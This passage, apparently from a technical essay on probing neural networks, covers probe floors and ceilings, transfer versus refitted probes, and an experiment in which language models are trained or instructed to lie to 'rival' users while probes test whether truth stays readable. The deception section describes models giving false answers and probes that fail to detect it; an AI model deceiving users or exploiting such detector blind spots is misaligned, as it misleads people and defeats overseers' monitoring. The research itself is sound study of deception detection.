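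Pixels also need to be split by image, because neighbouring pixels show the same wall or table and a random split would put parts of one surface on both sides. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk fitted their probe on 83,712 pixels from 327 images and tested it on as many pixels from 327 other images. They also grouped pixels by image in the cross-validation they used to choose the strength of the probe's penalty. For video or robot data, the natural group is the scene or the recording. A test set grouped this way has fewer independent examples than total examples, so the 327 test images may be a better guide to the uncertainty of the score than the 83,712 pixels.

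### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Suppose that the probe is simple, the split is clean and an untrained network scores much lower. The answer may still be in plain view in the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. Let T be the property, I the full input to the model, and O a restricted description of the input, such as the spelling of a place name without any knowledge of geography. The floor is the best R-squared that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best that any could reach from I:

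ρ_O² = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ρ_I² = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known. The difference between ceiling and floor, Δ = ρ_I² − ρ_O², is the headroom. If the probe's own held-out score is R_H², the share of the headroom that it recovers is

U_H = (R_H² − ρ_O²) / (ρ_I² − ρ_O²)

A probe's score is evidence of something beyond O only if it is above the floor. A probe can also score below the floor, which makes U_H negative. The ceiling follows from the data-processing inequality, because activations are a function of the input. Conditional probing already measures what a representation adds to a baseline, but it has no ceiling to compare that gain with.

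Garg's results for scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, show why the raw score can mislead. The probes predict a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity really varies between cells, and O is how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. The probe scored 0.81 in one dataset and 0.57 in another. The ceiling was 0.97 in both, but the floor was 0.60 in the first and 0.13 in the second. The probe therefore covered similar shares of the headroom between floor and ceiling, 57 and 52 per cent. Across four datasets, the shares ranged from 28 to 57 per cent.

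Outside simulations, the floor and the ceiling both have to be estimated. Garg fits several kinds of regression to O and to I, picks the best one for each on a selection set, and scores it on other examples. If either estimate is too low, the model looks better than it is.

### Four published claims

Garg applies the method to four well-known probing results on language models. The floors come from the text alone, using counts of short strings of characters or words, or, for Othello, from simple summaries of the game. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. Nobody can estimate the ceiling for the others, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive share. When a probe predicts categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of R-squared.

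| Property and probe | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places, Llama-2-7B / 70B | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places, 7B / 70B | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places, 7B / 70B | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello, black or white, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, black or white, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello, mine or yours, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
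| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes can read the coordinates of named places from Llama-2. For places around the world, spelling alone gives an R-squared of 0.61, about two-thirds of the published score, but the probes explain most of the remaining variance. For New York City, the larger model's R-squared of 0.36 is within the confidence interval for spelling alone (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but larger models may equally be better at using the borough names and numbers in the input text.

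When the same study probed for dates, the larger model's probes recovered 58 per cent of the headroom for historical figures, 54 per cent for news headlines and 86 per cent for books, films and other entertainment. The floor for entertainment was only 0.16, possibly because the published split keeps all of a creator's works on one side, so a probe cannot reuse spelling cues from one title to date another.

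A disc in Othello changes colour when the opponent encloses it, so a model that tracks the board has to compute these flips. Garg's richest floor is given which player placed each disc but never applies the flips. When the labels are black, white and empty, it gets 80 per cent of the squares right, compared with 74 per cent for the linear probe. This floor has an advantage because its method is nonlinear, but a linear floor still reaches 76 per cent. When the labels are "mine" and "yours", the linear probe gets 99 per cent, far above the floor, so a linear probe can read the effect of the flips from the activations with these labels.

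On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the wording of a statement predicts its truth no better than chance or only slightly better. The exceptions are the two sets of number comparisons, where a classifier that sees only the wording scores 0.99 and 0.97. A statement that one number is larger than another is usually true if the first number is large, so the classifier only needs to learn which number words go with which label. A high matched score on these two sets is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

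Garg also computes a floor for transfer tests by fitting the wording-only classifier on the source and testing it unchanged on the target. The probe scores are the ones Marks and Tegmark published for LLaMA-2-13B and 70B.

| Source | Target | Wording-only floor | Probe, 13B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
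| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.55 |

In the top two rows, the cues that worked on the source are useless on the target, but the probes still succeed, so wording cannot explain their scores. In the other two rows, the cues reverse on the target. A classifier that has learned to associate a large first number with truth gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the 13B probe does hardly better. For negated cities, the floor falls below chance because the classifier memorised pairs of city and country, which also spoils a random split of the combined data. Garg does not calculate shares of headroom for these two rows because a floor below chance is not a meaningful zero point.

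**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier that sees only the words of the conversation gets 92 to 98 per cent, and each probe's accuracy falls within the classifier's confidence interval. The classifier does about as well with the user's messages alone. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was meant to reveal that attribute. Part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the text, since a classifier fitted on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's gets only 76 to 90 per cent. The results neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its users. Because the word classifier leaves so little room for a higher score, the shares in the table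 are also unstable, and comparing the raw scores is safer.

### The floor depends on the question

What belongs in O depends on the question being asked, and no calculation can settle it. Garg's Othello floors add information in steps. The lowest uses only the square's position and the number of moves so far, and gets 62 per cent right. Adding details of the last few moves raises this to 66 per cent, and also adding who placed each disc raises it to 80. The nonlinear probe for black and white recovers 72 per cent of the headroom above the lowest floor and 45 per cent of the headroom above the highest. The lowest floor suits the question of whether the activations carry any record of the game, and the highest suits the question of whether the model computes flips.

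The choice of floor sometimes makes little difference. Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a model for tables of data, to predict the gap between two energy levels of a molecule, and then probed it for each level separately. When a broad set of physical properties replaced a list of atoms as the floor, the share of headroom fell only from 71 to 69 per cent for one level and from 86 to 82 per cent for the other. Recordings from an animal's brain during a reaching task gave similarly stable results, though the ceiling there is not a strict limit, because brain activity can contain information the experimenters did not measure.

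When the input is text, the words of a statement are all the model receives, so a perfect predictor with unlimited knowledge could extract as much from O as from I, and the formulas would make the floor equal to the ceiling. Garg instead estimates something closer to usable information, which is how well ordinary classifiers can predict the label from surface features when trained only on the probe's own training examples. A stronger text classifier would raise the floor. The headroom above the floor includes both facts the model memorised in training and anything it worked out, and separating the two requires another test. Garg recommends choosing O before looking at the probe scores and reporting several floors where no single choice is natural.

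### When a score falls because the data changed

Reference points also change with the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of 32 simulated studies into one estimate. Each study i reports an effect and a sampling variance σ_i², but the underlying effects also vary across studies, with a hidden variance τ². The ideal weight for a study is 1 / (σ_i² + τ²), and the probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O is the list of sampling variances, and the reported effects are the extra evidence from which a model could infer τ².

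Garg then changed the simulation so that sampling error accounted for most of the variance (a median share of 0.71, up from 0.31). For the largest model, the probe's R-squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the model's own squared error rose twelvefold. The ceiling, which Garg could compute exactly because the simulation is fully known, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82, which is no real change given the variation between training runs, so the drop in R-squared doesn't show that the representation had stopped working. The R-squared of a probe for τ² itself fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while its share of headroom went from 0.84 to 0.85.

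Headroom can shrink because the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor towards the ceiling, or because the evidence hardly reveals the hidden quantity, which lowers the ceiling towards the floor. The second was the main cause here. Conditional probing alone would not have shown that the headroom had shrunk. With linear probes, the gain from adding the activations to O fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom had also nearly halved, from 0.62 to 0.33.

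Garg probably fitted new probes after the shift, in which case this was not a transfer test. Garg doesn't state this directly, but the paper's appendix strongly suggests it. Every probe has its own fitting, selection and test examples, and Garg estimates the reference points separately before and after the shift. On the shifted data, the linear probe scored 0.40, almost the same as the 0.41 from a linear regression on the full input. A probe carried over from the original data would be unlikely to come so close. The 0.40 is therefore best read as a refitted target score. It indicates that the information was still about as extractable as the new data allowed, but it doesn't show whether the original probe could have extracted it.

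## What is measured when the calibration and measurement data differ?

A transfer score tests one frozen set of probe weights on data that differ from the calibration data, without any search for weights that suit the new data. A matched score also comes from a single set of weights, but calibration chose them to suit the kind of data they are scored on.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar et al. (2022) fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features of image networks, then tested them on new images from the same distribution (the source) and on images from a different one (the target). Across ten pairs of datasets, accuracy averaged 83 per cent on the source and 66 per cent on the target. These averages don't show whether the target features contain less information about the classes, or contain just as much but the classifiers fail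 to use it correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose that the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and that the representation has two activations. In the source, each equals the label plus its own Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

x₁ = Y + n₁, x₂ = Y + n₂

In the target, the second activation carries the label with its sign flipped:

x₁ = Y + n₁, x₂ = −Y + n₂

The best readout on the source adds the two activations, x₁ and x₂, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive. The sum is 2Y plus noise with a standard deviation of √2, so the readout's accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = 92.1 per cent, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. On the target, the label cancels out of the sum, leaving only noise, so the same readout is 50 per cent accurate. A probe refitted on the target uses x₁ − x₂ instead, which is 2Y plus noise of the same size, so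 its accuracy is again 92.1 per cent.

When a probe is calibrated on equal numbers of source and target examples, x₂ agrees with the label in half of the data and opposes it in the other half. The probe therefore puts no weight on x₂ and uses only x₁, so its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1 per cent on both datasets. A nonlinear probe could not be more accurate, because x₂ has the same distribution for both labels in the pooled data.

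| Score | Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | x₁ + x₂ | 92.1% |
| Transfer | x₁ + x₂ | 50.0% |
| Refitted target | x₁ − x₂ | 92.1% |
| Pooled | x₁ | 84.1% |

### Why success says more than failure

Let G be the family of probes, A_T(g) the expected accuracy of probe g on the target, and g_S the probe calibrated on the source. Since g_S is itself a member of G,

max over g in G of A_T(g) ≥ A_T(g_S)

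The left side is the accuracy of the best possible probe for the target, and a refitted target score is an estimate of it. A high transfer score therefore shows that the label can be extracted from the target activations with at least that accuracy. If g_S had scored 90 per cent on the target, some linear readout of the target activations would reach at least 90 per cent.

A low transfer score does not set a corresponding upper limit on how much information the target activations carry. If both target activations in the example are replaced with pure noise, the frozen probe again scores 50 per cent, but now so does every other probe. The transfer score is therefore the same whether the target activations carry as much information as the source activations or none.

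The same argument applies when information is measured in bits. On the target data, the frozen probe's loss is at least that of the best probe in its family, so the entropy of the labels minus the frozen probe's loss is a lower bound on the usable information. The frozen probe therefore succeeds if its loss is lower than that of the best probe that ignores the activations.

The inequality applies to the best probe in the family, and refitting on a finite sample may not find that probe. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe calibrated on Wikipedia text did better on web text than the probe calibrated on web text. When labelled target examples are scarce, the frozen probe may give the better estimate of what is extractable, so the higher of the two scores is a reasonable lower bound.

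A score well below chance is good evidence that the information is present, while a score at chance does not settle whether it is. If both activations had changed sign in the target, for example, the frozen probe would have scored 7.9 per cent, and swapping its two answers would have given 92.1 per cent.

Mavani and colleagues interpret their own failed transfer in line with this. They calibrated a probe on Toto's activations to predict coordination, roughly the share of a system's measurements that are about to move in the same direction. When they applied the probe to other collections of time series without changing its weights or input standardisation, R-squared was negative. They did not refit the probe on those series, so they leave open whether Toto represents coordination there.

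### Splitting the drop into three parts

With all four scores available, the drop from the matched score M to the transfer score X splits into three differences. R is the refitted target score, and P is the pooled probe's score on the target examples alone:

M − X = (M − R) + (R − P) + (P − X)

The equation holds for any four numbers, since R and P cancel. It is useful because each difference has its own interpretation. In the example, the drop of 42.1 points splits as follows.

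- **Less information in the target:** 92.1 − 92.1 = 0 points. A fresh probe does as well on the target as the original did on the source.
- **The cost of one shared readout:** 92.1 − 84.1 = 8.0 points. No single readout can use x₂ on both datasets, so a probe that has to serve both gives it up.
- **The source data having picked the wrong readout:** 84.1 − 50.0 = 34.1 points. A readout that works fairly well on both datasets exists, but calibration on the source preferred another.

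Calibration had a good reason for its choice. On the source, x₁ + x₂ is 8.0 points more accurate than x₁ alone, and the source data contain no hint that this gain will cost 34.1 points elsewhere. (Had the two readouts agreed on every source example, a situation known as aliasing, the data could not have favoured either.)

If the target activations are pure noise, the total drop is still 42.1 points, but the first part accounts for all of it. The first part also includes any drop in the ceiling, as in Garg's simulated studies, where the shifted data contained less evidence about the hidden quantity. The first part can be negative when the label is easier to extract on the target than on the source.

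For ideal probes, the other two parts cannot be negative. The second compares the best readout for the target with another readout on the same data, and the other readout cannot do better. The third cannot be negative if the pooled probe minimises the sum of the source and target errors. Its source error cannot be lower than that of g_S, the best probe on the source, so if its target error were higher than g_S's, its total error would be higher too, and g_S would have the smaller sum. A negative value in a real experiment therefore points to noise, too few examples, or a calibration loss that differs from the score.

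The split between the second and third parts also depends on the mixture in the pooled data. If nine-tenths of the examples came from the source, the most accurate linear readout would keep some weight on x₂. Its accuracy would be 91.4 per cent on the source and 64.1 per cent on the target. The loss from sharing would then appear to be 28.0 points, and the loss from the wrong choice 14.1 points. Equal weighting is a sensible default, but a study that reports such a breakdown needs to state the proportions.

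### The domain adaptation bound

The theory of domain adaptation has a quantity closely related to the cost of sharing. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask when a classifier trained on a source will work on a target. For a family of classifiers and any member h, with error rates ε_S(h) on the source and ε_T(h) on the target, they prove that

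ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ

The divergence d measures how differently the two datasets look to this family. Take any two classifiers in the family and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The largest difference over all pairs, doubled, is d. The joint error λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve:

λ = min over h of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

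To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

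In the worked example, h* is the readout that uses x₁ alone. It is wrong 15.9 per cent of the time on each dataset, so λ is 0.317. The best probe for each dataset separately is wrong 7.9 per cent of the time, and those two errors account for 0.157 of λ. The remaining 0.160 comes from using one readout for both datasets, which adds 8.0 percentage points of error on each. The second part of the breakdown is the 8.0 points added on the target.

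λ can be large either because the best readouts for the two datasets conflict or because one dataset has little information to extract. With pure noise in the target, λ rises to 0.579, although sharing one readout across both datasets adds no error. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, no classifier does well on both datasets, so we cannot expect to find a good one for the target from source data alone. Since λ is a minimum, it cannot exceed the sum of any one probe's matched and transfer errors, so if a probe scores well on both datasets, λ must be small.

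The bound is less helpful for predicting a transfer score. A readout that uses only the sign of x₁ and one that uses only the sign of x₂ disagree on 26.7 per cent of source examples and 73.3 per cent of target examples. No other pair's disagreement rate changes more between source and target, so ½ d is 0.466. Adding the source error of 0.079 and λ gives an upper limit of 0.862 on the target error, while the actual target error is 0.5, the same as guessing.

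Estimating d from samples makes the bound looser still, although it needs no labels. If each dataset supplies m examples, the bound gains a term

4 √[(2k log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails and k is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility. For a linear probe on the 5,120 activations of LLaMA-2-13B, k is 5,121, and this term alone is above 1 even with a million examples from each dataset. An upper limit of more than 100 per cent on an error rate is no limit at all. And λ can be estimated only with labels from both datasets, in which case one might as well measure the transfer score directly.

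### Shifts of offset and scale

Some transfer failures involve no change in where the label is, only in the numbers around it. Leave the signs in the example alone and add 3 to both activations in the target:

x₁ = Y + 3 + n₁, x₂ = Y + 3 + n₂

The frozen probe still adds the two activations and compares the sum with zero. But the sum now averages 8 for positive examples and 4 for negative ones, so the probe classifies nearly every example as positive. Its accuracy is 50.1 per cent, almost exactly what it was when x₂ changed sign. AUROC fell to 0.5 after the sign flip, but it stays at its source value of 0.977 after the offset shift because the probe still ranks the examples in the same order.

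For any linear probe, adding a constant vector c to every target representation adds the same number, w · c, to every score, so AUROC on the target stays the same. Multiplying all the activations by the same positive number also preserves the order of the scores. Scaling them by different amounts may change the order, because it changes how much each activation contributes to the score. The offset leaves AUROC unchanged only within a dataset. If a researcher ranks source and target examples in one list, the offset can change the AUROC.

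R-squared is sensitive to both kinds of shift. A linear regression fitted to the source predicts Y as (x₁ + x₂)/3, with an R-squared of 0.67. Tripling both activations in the target lowers the R-squared to −2, and adding 3 to both lowers it to −3.3. The correlation between prediction and label is 0.82 in all three cases. Tripling the activations doesn't change accuracy at a threshold of zero, but it pushes a logistic probe's probabilities far too close to 0 or 1.

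The three-part breakdown has the same sensitivities. With the offset of 3, logistic regression on the pooled data places its threshold halfway between the two datasets and gets 62 per cent accuracy on the target. Measured by accuracy, about 30 of the 42 points lost then come from sharing one probe, even though the same direction carries the label in both datasets. With AUROC computed within each dataset, there is no drop to break down. Reporting both versions is useful because the difference between them shows how much of the loss comes from the threshold.

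Correcting an offset or scale does not necessarily take labels. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, propose whitening each dataset, which means subtracting the mean μ of its representations and multiplying by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix Σ:

x → Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

After this step, the best linear classifiers for the separate datasets pointed in more similar directions. The full method has to work without access to the test dataset, so it uses the average covariance of the training datasets and constrains the classifier to be neutral at each dataset's mean. On Office-Home, a benchmark of images from four domains, it was about 3 points more accurate in every domain than an ordinary linear classifier on the same features.

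Whitening cannot improve the frozen probe's accuracy in the original example. Flipping the sign of the label in x₂ changes the sign of the covariance between the two activations but leaves their means and variances unchanged. After whitening, the label is still in x₁ + x₂ on the source and in x₁ − x₂ on the target, so the probe's accuracy stays at 50 per cent. Labelled target examples, or knowing in advance which activation is stable, would show which one to trust.

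### Three probe tests on a robot controller

Ruiz and colleagues ran the matched, transfer and refitted tests on the same model, Pi0, while it learned ten tasks one after another. Pi0 could still do earlier tasks in the original scenes, but its success rate in altered scenes often fell to around zero after it learned one or two more tasks. They intended the probes to help explain this difference.

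The activations came from the part of the model that combines images with language and the part that produces actions. Within each part, they were averaged over tokens to get one vector per frame. The probes for the gripper and object positions were ordinary linear regressions without a penalty. Pi0 receives the robot's joint readings as input, which makes the gripper's position comparatively easy to extract. The object's position has to come from the images, so it is a harder test. Cross-validation kept all frames from an episode on the same side of the split.

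The transferred probe performed worst of the three in more than 90 per cent of cases for both positions. For the object, the median transfer R-squared was −1.32 on the image-and-language activations and −3.33 on the action activations. The refitted probes usually did better but did not match the source probes. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the activations in altered scenes still hold much of the relevant information, but in a form that the source readout cannot use. They describe these activations as misaligned.

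The three scores support the first half of that conclusion well. The gap between the source score and the refitted score matches the first part of the breakdown, and the gap between the refitted and transfer scores covers the other two parts together. Without a pooled probe, nobody can tell whether a single readout could have served both kinds of scene. "Misaligned" could therefore mean several things, from a changed direction to a simple offset. The sizes of the negative medians don't help distinguish them, since an offset alone lowered R-squared to −3.3 in the worked example.

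The first part is also uncertain. A few of the altered conditions had only four to ten scenes, which may have lowered the refitted probes' scores. R-squared divides the squared error by the label's variance, so if the robot failed to move the object, even a small error in centimetres could produce a poor score. The results come from one model, one training method and one random seed. The consistent ordering is more persuasive than any individual value.

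### Refitting the last layer of a vision network

The last layer of an image classifier is a linear readout of the activations below it, calibrated on the training data along with the rest of the network. Replacing it with a readout calibrated on shifted data can show whether a failure on that data comes from the features or only from the readout. Most of the early evidence is from 2022.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that had learned a shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95 per cent of the training images show the bird against its matching background, water or land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. The researchers froze the network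 and fitted a new last layer to a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. On CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair colour is the label and gender the shortcut, it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent on CelebA. Dropping x₂ in the worked example involves the same trade-off. The background is a useful clue as long as the correlation holds, so a readout that no longer relies on it does a little worse on the source.

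They also showed how much a transfer score depends on the target. A network trained on birds that always had the matching background scored 38.4 per cent in the worst group when birds and backgrounds could conflict. The same network with the same readout scored 94 per cent when the backgrounds were replaced by plain grey. Only the first target contains misleading backgrounds, so the 38.4 per cent alone would have greatly understated how well the network could recognise birds.

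This network had been trained on many other images before it saw Waterbirds, so it may have learned about birds from them. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. When the top half always agreed with the label in training, the networks scored 0 per cent on the worst group in a test set where the halves could disagree. Logistic regression on the same frozen features, fitted to balanced data, still recovered the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed clothes or harder digits. Accuracy was lower in the most difficult pairing, where the bottom half showed a car or a truck, so a perfect shortcut can leave the harder feature less extractable.

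Rosenfeld and colleagues asked a similar question about datasets in different visual styles. They trained a network on several of them, froze its features, and then fitted a new linear classifier to examples from both the training datasets and the test dataset. They call this "cheating" because a method for generalising to new data is not supposed to see the test dataset. They still scored the classifier on images it had not been fitted to. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 per cent higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all the datasets, though in a few cases the gap was around 5 points.

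This is a pooled score, because a single new classifier had to work on every dataset, and it supports a stronger conclusion than a refitted score would. The features were informative about the test dataset, and one readout could use them on all the datasets with little loss in performance. Most of the original shortfall therefore belongs in the third part of the breakdown, the loss from fitting the wrong readout on the source data. Having many features to fit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a control the same procedure did not reliably work on the features the network had before training on these datasets.

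Both studies looked only at the features just below the last layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, compared these features with those from earlier layers. They call a probe "few-shot" if it is calibrated on data from the shifted distribution and "zero-shot" if it is calibrated on the original training data. The scores of these probes correspond roughly to a refitted target score and a transfer score. On Waterbirds, refitted probes reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9 per cent on the penultimate layer and 94.0 per cent on the layer before it, while transferred probes reached 79.4 and 86.7 per cent. Refitted probes therefore did almost equally well on the two layers, but the gap between refitting and transfer was about twice as large at the penultimate layer.

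Elsewhere, the choice of layer mattered more. On CelebA, the transferred probe improved from 56.0 per cent on the penultimate layer to 82.0 per cent on the best earlier layer. On a version with coloured digits, even refitted probes did 16.8 points better on an earlier layer of a convolutional network, so the penultimate layer had lost some extractable information. Vision transformers showed much smaller differences between layers, and in one case the penultimate layer was slightly better.

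Uselis and Oh used labelled examples from the shifted distribution to choose the layer and other settings, so their "zero-shot" scores do not measure transfer alone. The network had also been trained on their source examples, and a network may treat memorised images differently from new images of the same kind. They found signs of this within the rare groups, where training and test images were further apart at the penultimate layer than at earlier ones, relative to the spread of the training images. Part of the transfer gap may therefore come from moving from familiar to unfamiliar images, even when the combination of bird and background is the same.

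Uselis and Oh found that refitting the last layer on the network's original training data already improved worst-group accuracy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports improvements when the new layer was fitted on data held out from training but as imbalanced as the rest, and its experiments did not support its first explanation. So balanced or shifted data cannot be the only reason a new last layer beats the old one. A cleaner comparison would be to leave out the network's own last layer and fit two new probes in the same way, one on held-out source examples and one on target examples, then score both on the same target test set.

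## Why can a probe fail on new data when the information is still there?

In the worked example, transfer failed because an activation that matched the label on the source was opposite to it on the target. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built an experiment with the same structure inside a language model. The probe fails there because of aliasing, in which two candidate labels agree on every calibration example, so the fitted probe could be tracking either one.

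### A game with an ally and a rival

Each trial opens with a system prompt that states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. To play well, the model has to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter, using a code given in the question, for example L for 0 and K for 1. The letters change on every trial, so no letter stands for a fixed answer.

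Jayabahu records four labels for each trial. With the flag at 1 and the code above, they are:

| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The truth for an ally, the opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | 0 if the correct reply is the alphabetically first of the two letters, otherwise 1 | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted answer | The bit that the model's reply stands for | Varies | Varies |

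Some of the models learned the game by reinforcement learning. In the original reward scheme, a model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for a false answer. With a rival, it earned 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. Other models had no such training and were only instructed to deceive rivals.

The probes are logistic regressions on the activations at the end of the prompt. Jayabahu calibrated some on ally trials alone and others on both ally and rival trials, then tested them all on held-out rival trials. The probes calibrated only on ally trials therefore give transfer scores, and the others are pooled probes scored on the target.

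### Why ally trials cannot settle what the probe measures

On ally trials, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are the same. Fitting a truth probe on these trials therefore uses the same activations and labels as fitting a prescribed-answer probe, and gives the same weights.

On rival trials, each label is the opposite of the other, which fixes how the probe's two AUROCs are related. To see how, suppose that two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The trial with the true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the truth AUROC is 0.25. Scored against the prescribed answer, every positive example becomes negative and vice versa. The other three pairs now count as correct, and the AUROC is 0.75. In general, with ties counting as half,

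AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

This follows from the labels alone. Jayabahu checked it at 751 combinations of model and layer, and the largest deviation was a rounding error. The check tests the software and provides no evidence about language models.

The identity does not determine whether the truth AUROC will be near 0, 0.5 or 1. That depends on how strongly the activations carry each label. Let t be the truth and a the prescribed answer, both written as +1 or −1, and suppose that

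x₁ = s₁t + n₁, x₂ = s₂a + n₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. On ally trials a equals t, and the best readout is s₁x₁ + s₂x₂. On rival trials a equals −t, so the same readout gives (s₁² − s₂²)t plus noise, and its truth AUROC is

Φ(√2 (s₁² − s₂²) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Equal strengths give an AUROC of 0.5, as in the earlier example. If the prescribed answer is three times as strong as the truth (s₁ = 1, s₂ = 3), the AUROC is 0.0002, and if the strengths are reversed, it is 0.9998. On ally trials the AUROC is almost exactly 1 in both cases, so a matched score does not show whether the probe will fail on new data.

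The AUROC would also be close to 0 if s₁ were zero and the network carried only the prescribed answer. An inverted score shows that the probe ranks rival trials by something related to the truth, but not whether the truth has its own direction. Calibrating on a balanced mixture of both roles can settle this, because a linear probe can then beat chance only through x₁, as in the earlier example. An extra activation that marks the role would not help, because the truth is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the role, which no linear probe can compute from those two inputs.

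### What the probes scored

These are the truth AUROCs on rival trials at each model's final layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
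| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first row, somebody who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that training had taught Gemma to hide or forget the truth. The mixed probe ranks the same rival trials perfectly from the same activations. (There were about 150 of them, so 1.000 does not rule out errors on new trials.)

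The two probes also use different directions at the final layer. The cosine between their weights is 0.98 at layer 4 of Gemma and 0.53 at the last layer, whereas it would be −1 if the mixed probe were the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. The ally-fitted probe ranks the truth correctly in the early layers and starts to fail around layer 24 of 42. The mixed probe reaches 1.000 by layer 4 and stays there. This pattern would arise if the answer became the stronger signal in the later layers.

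The ally-fitted probe did not invert on the last two models. Both models told allies the truth but gave every rival the same answer, Llama always 1 and Mistral always 0. Since the secret bit is balanced, about half of those answers were false, so the models could appear to lie half of the time. The prescribed answer is still the opposite of the truth on rival trials, so the identity holds, but the probe mostly follows the truth. This may be because x₂ carries the answer the model is about to give rather than the one the task prescribes. With a constant answer, x₂ would no longer oppose the truth on rival trials, and the AUROC in the toy model with equal strengths would be 0.84. Scoring the probe against the emitted answer on trials where the model errs would test this, but Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

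Reward training does not cause the inversion. Jayabahu's first comparison suggested that it did, because the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on a reward-trained Llama and at least 0.985 on an instructed one. But the instructed Llama lied to rivals on only 73.5 per cent of trials. In eight pairs of models that all told allies the truth and lied to rivals every time, the probe scored 0.000 with both kinds of training. The rate of lying does not predict the score well either. In three training runs of Llama, the score stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying on more than 90 per cent of rival trials, then fell sharply, whereas the score for the instructed Gemma in the table was inverted at a lying rate of 79.7 per cent.

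### Limits of the mixed probe's result

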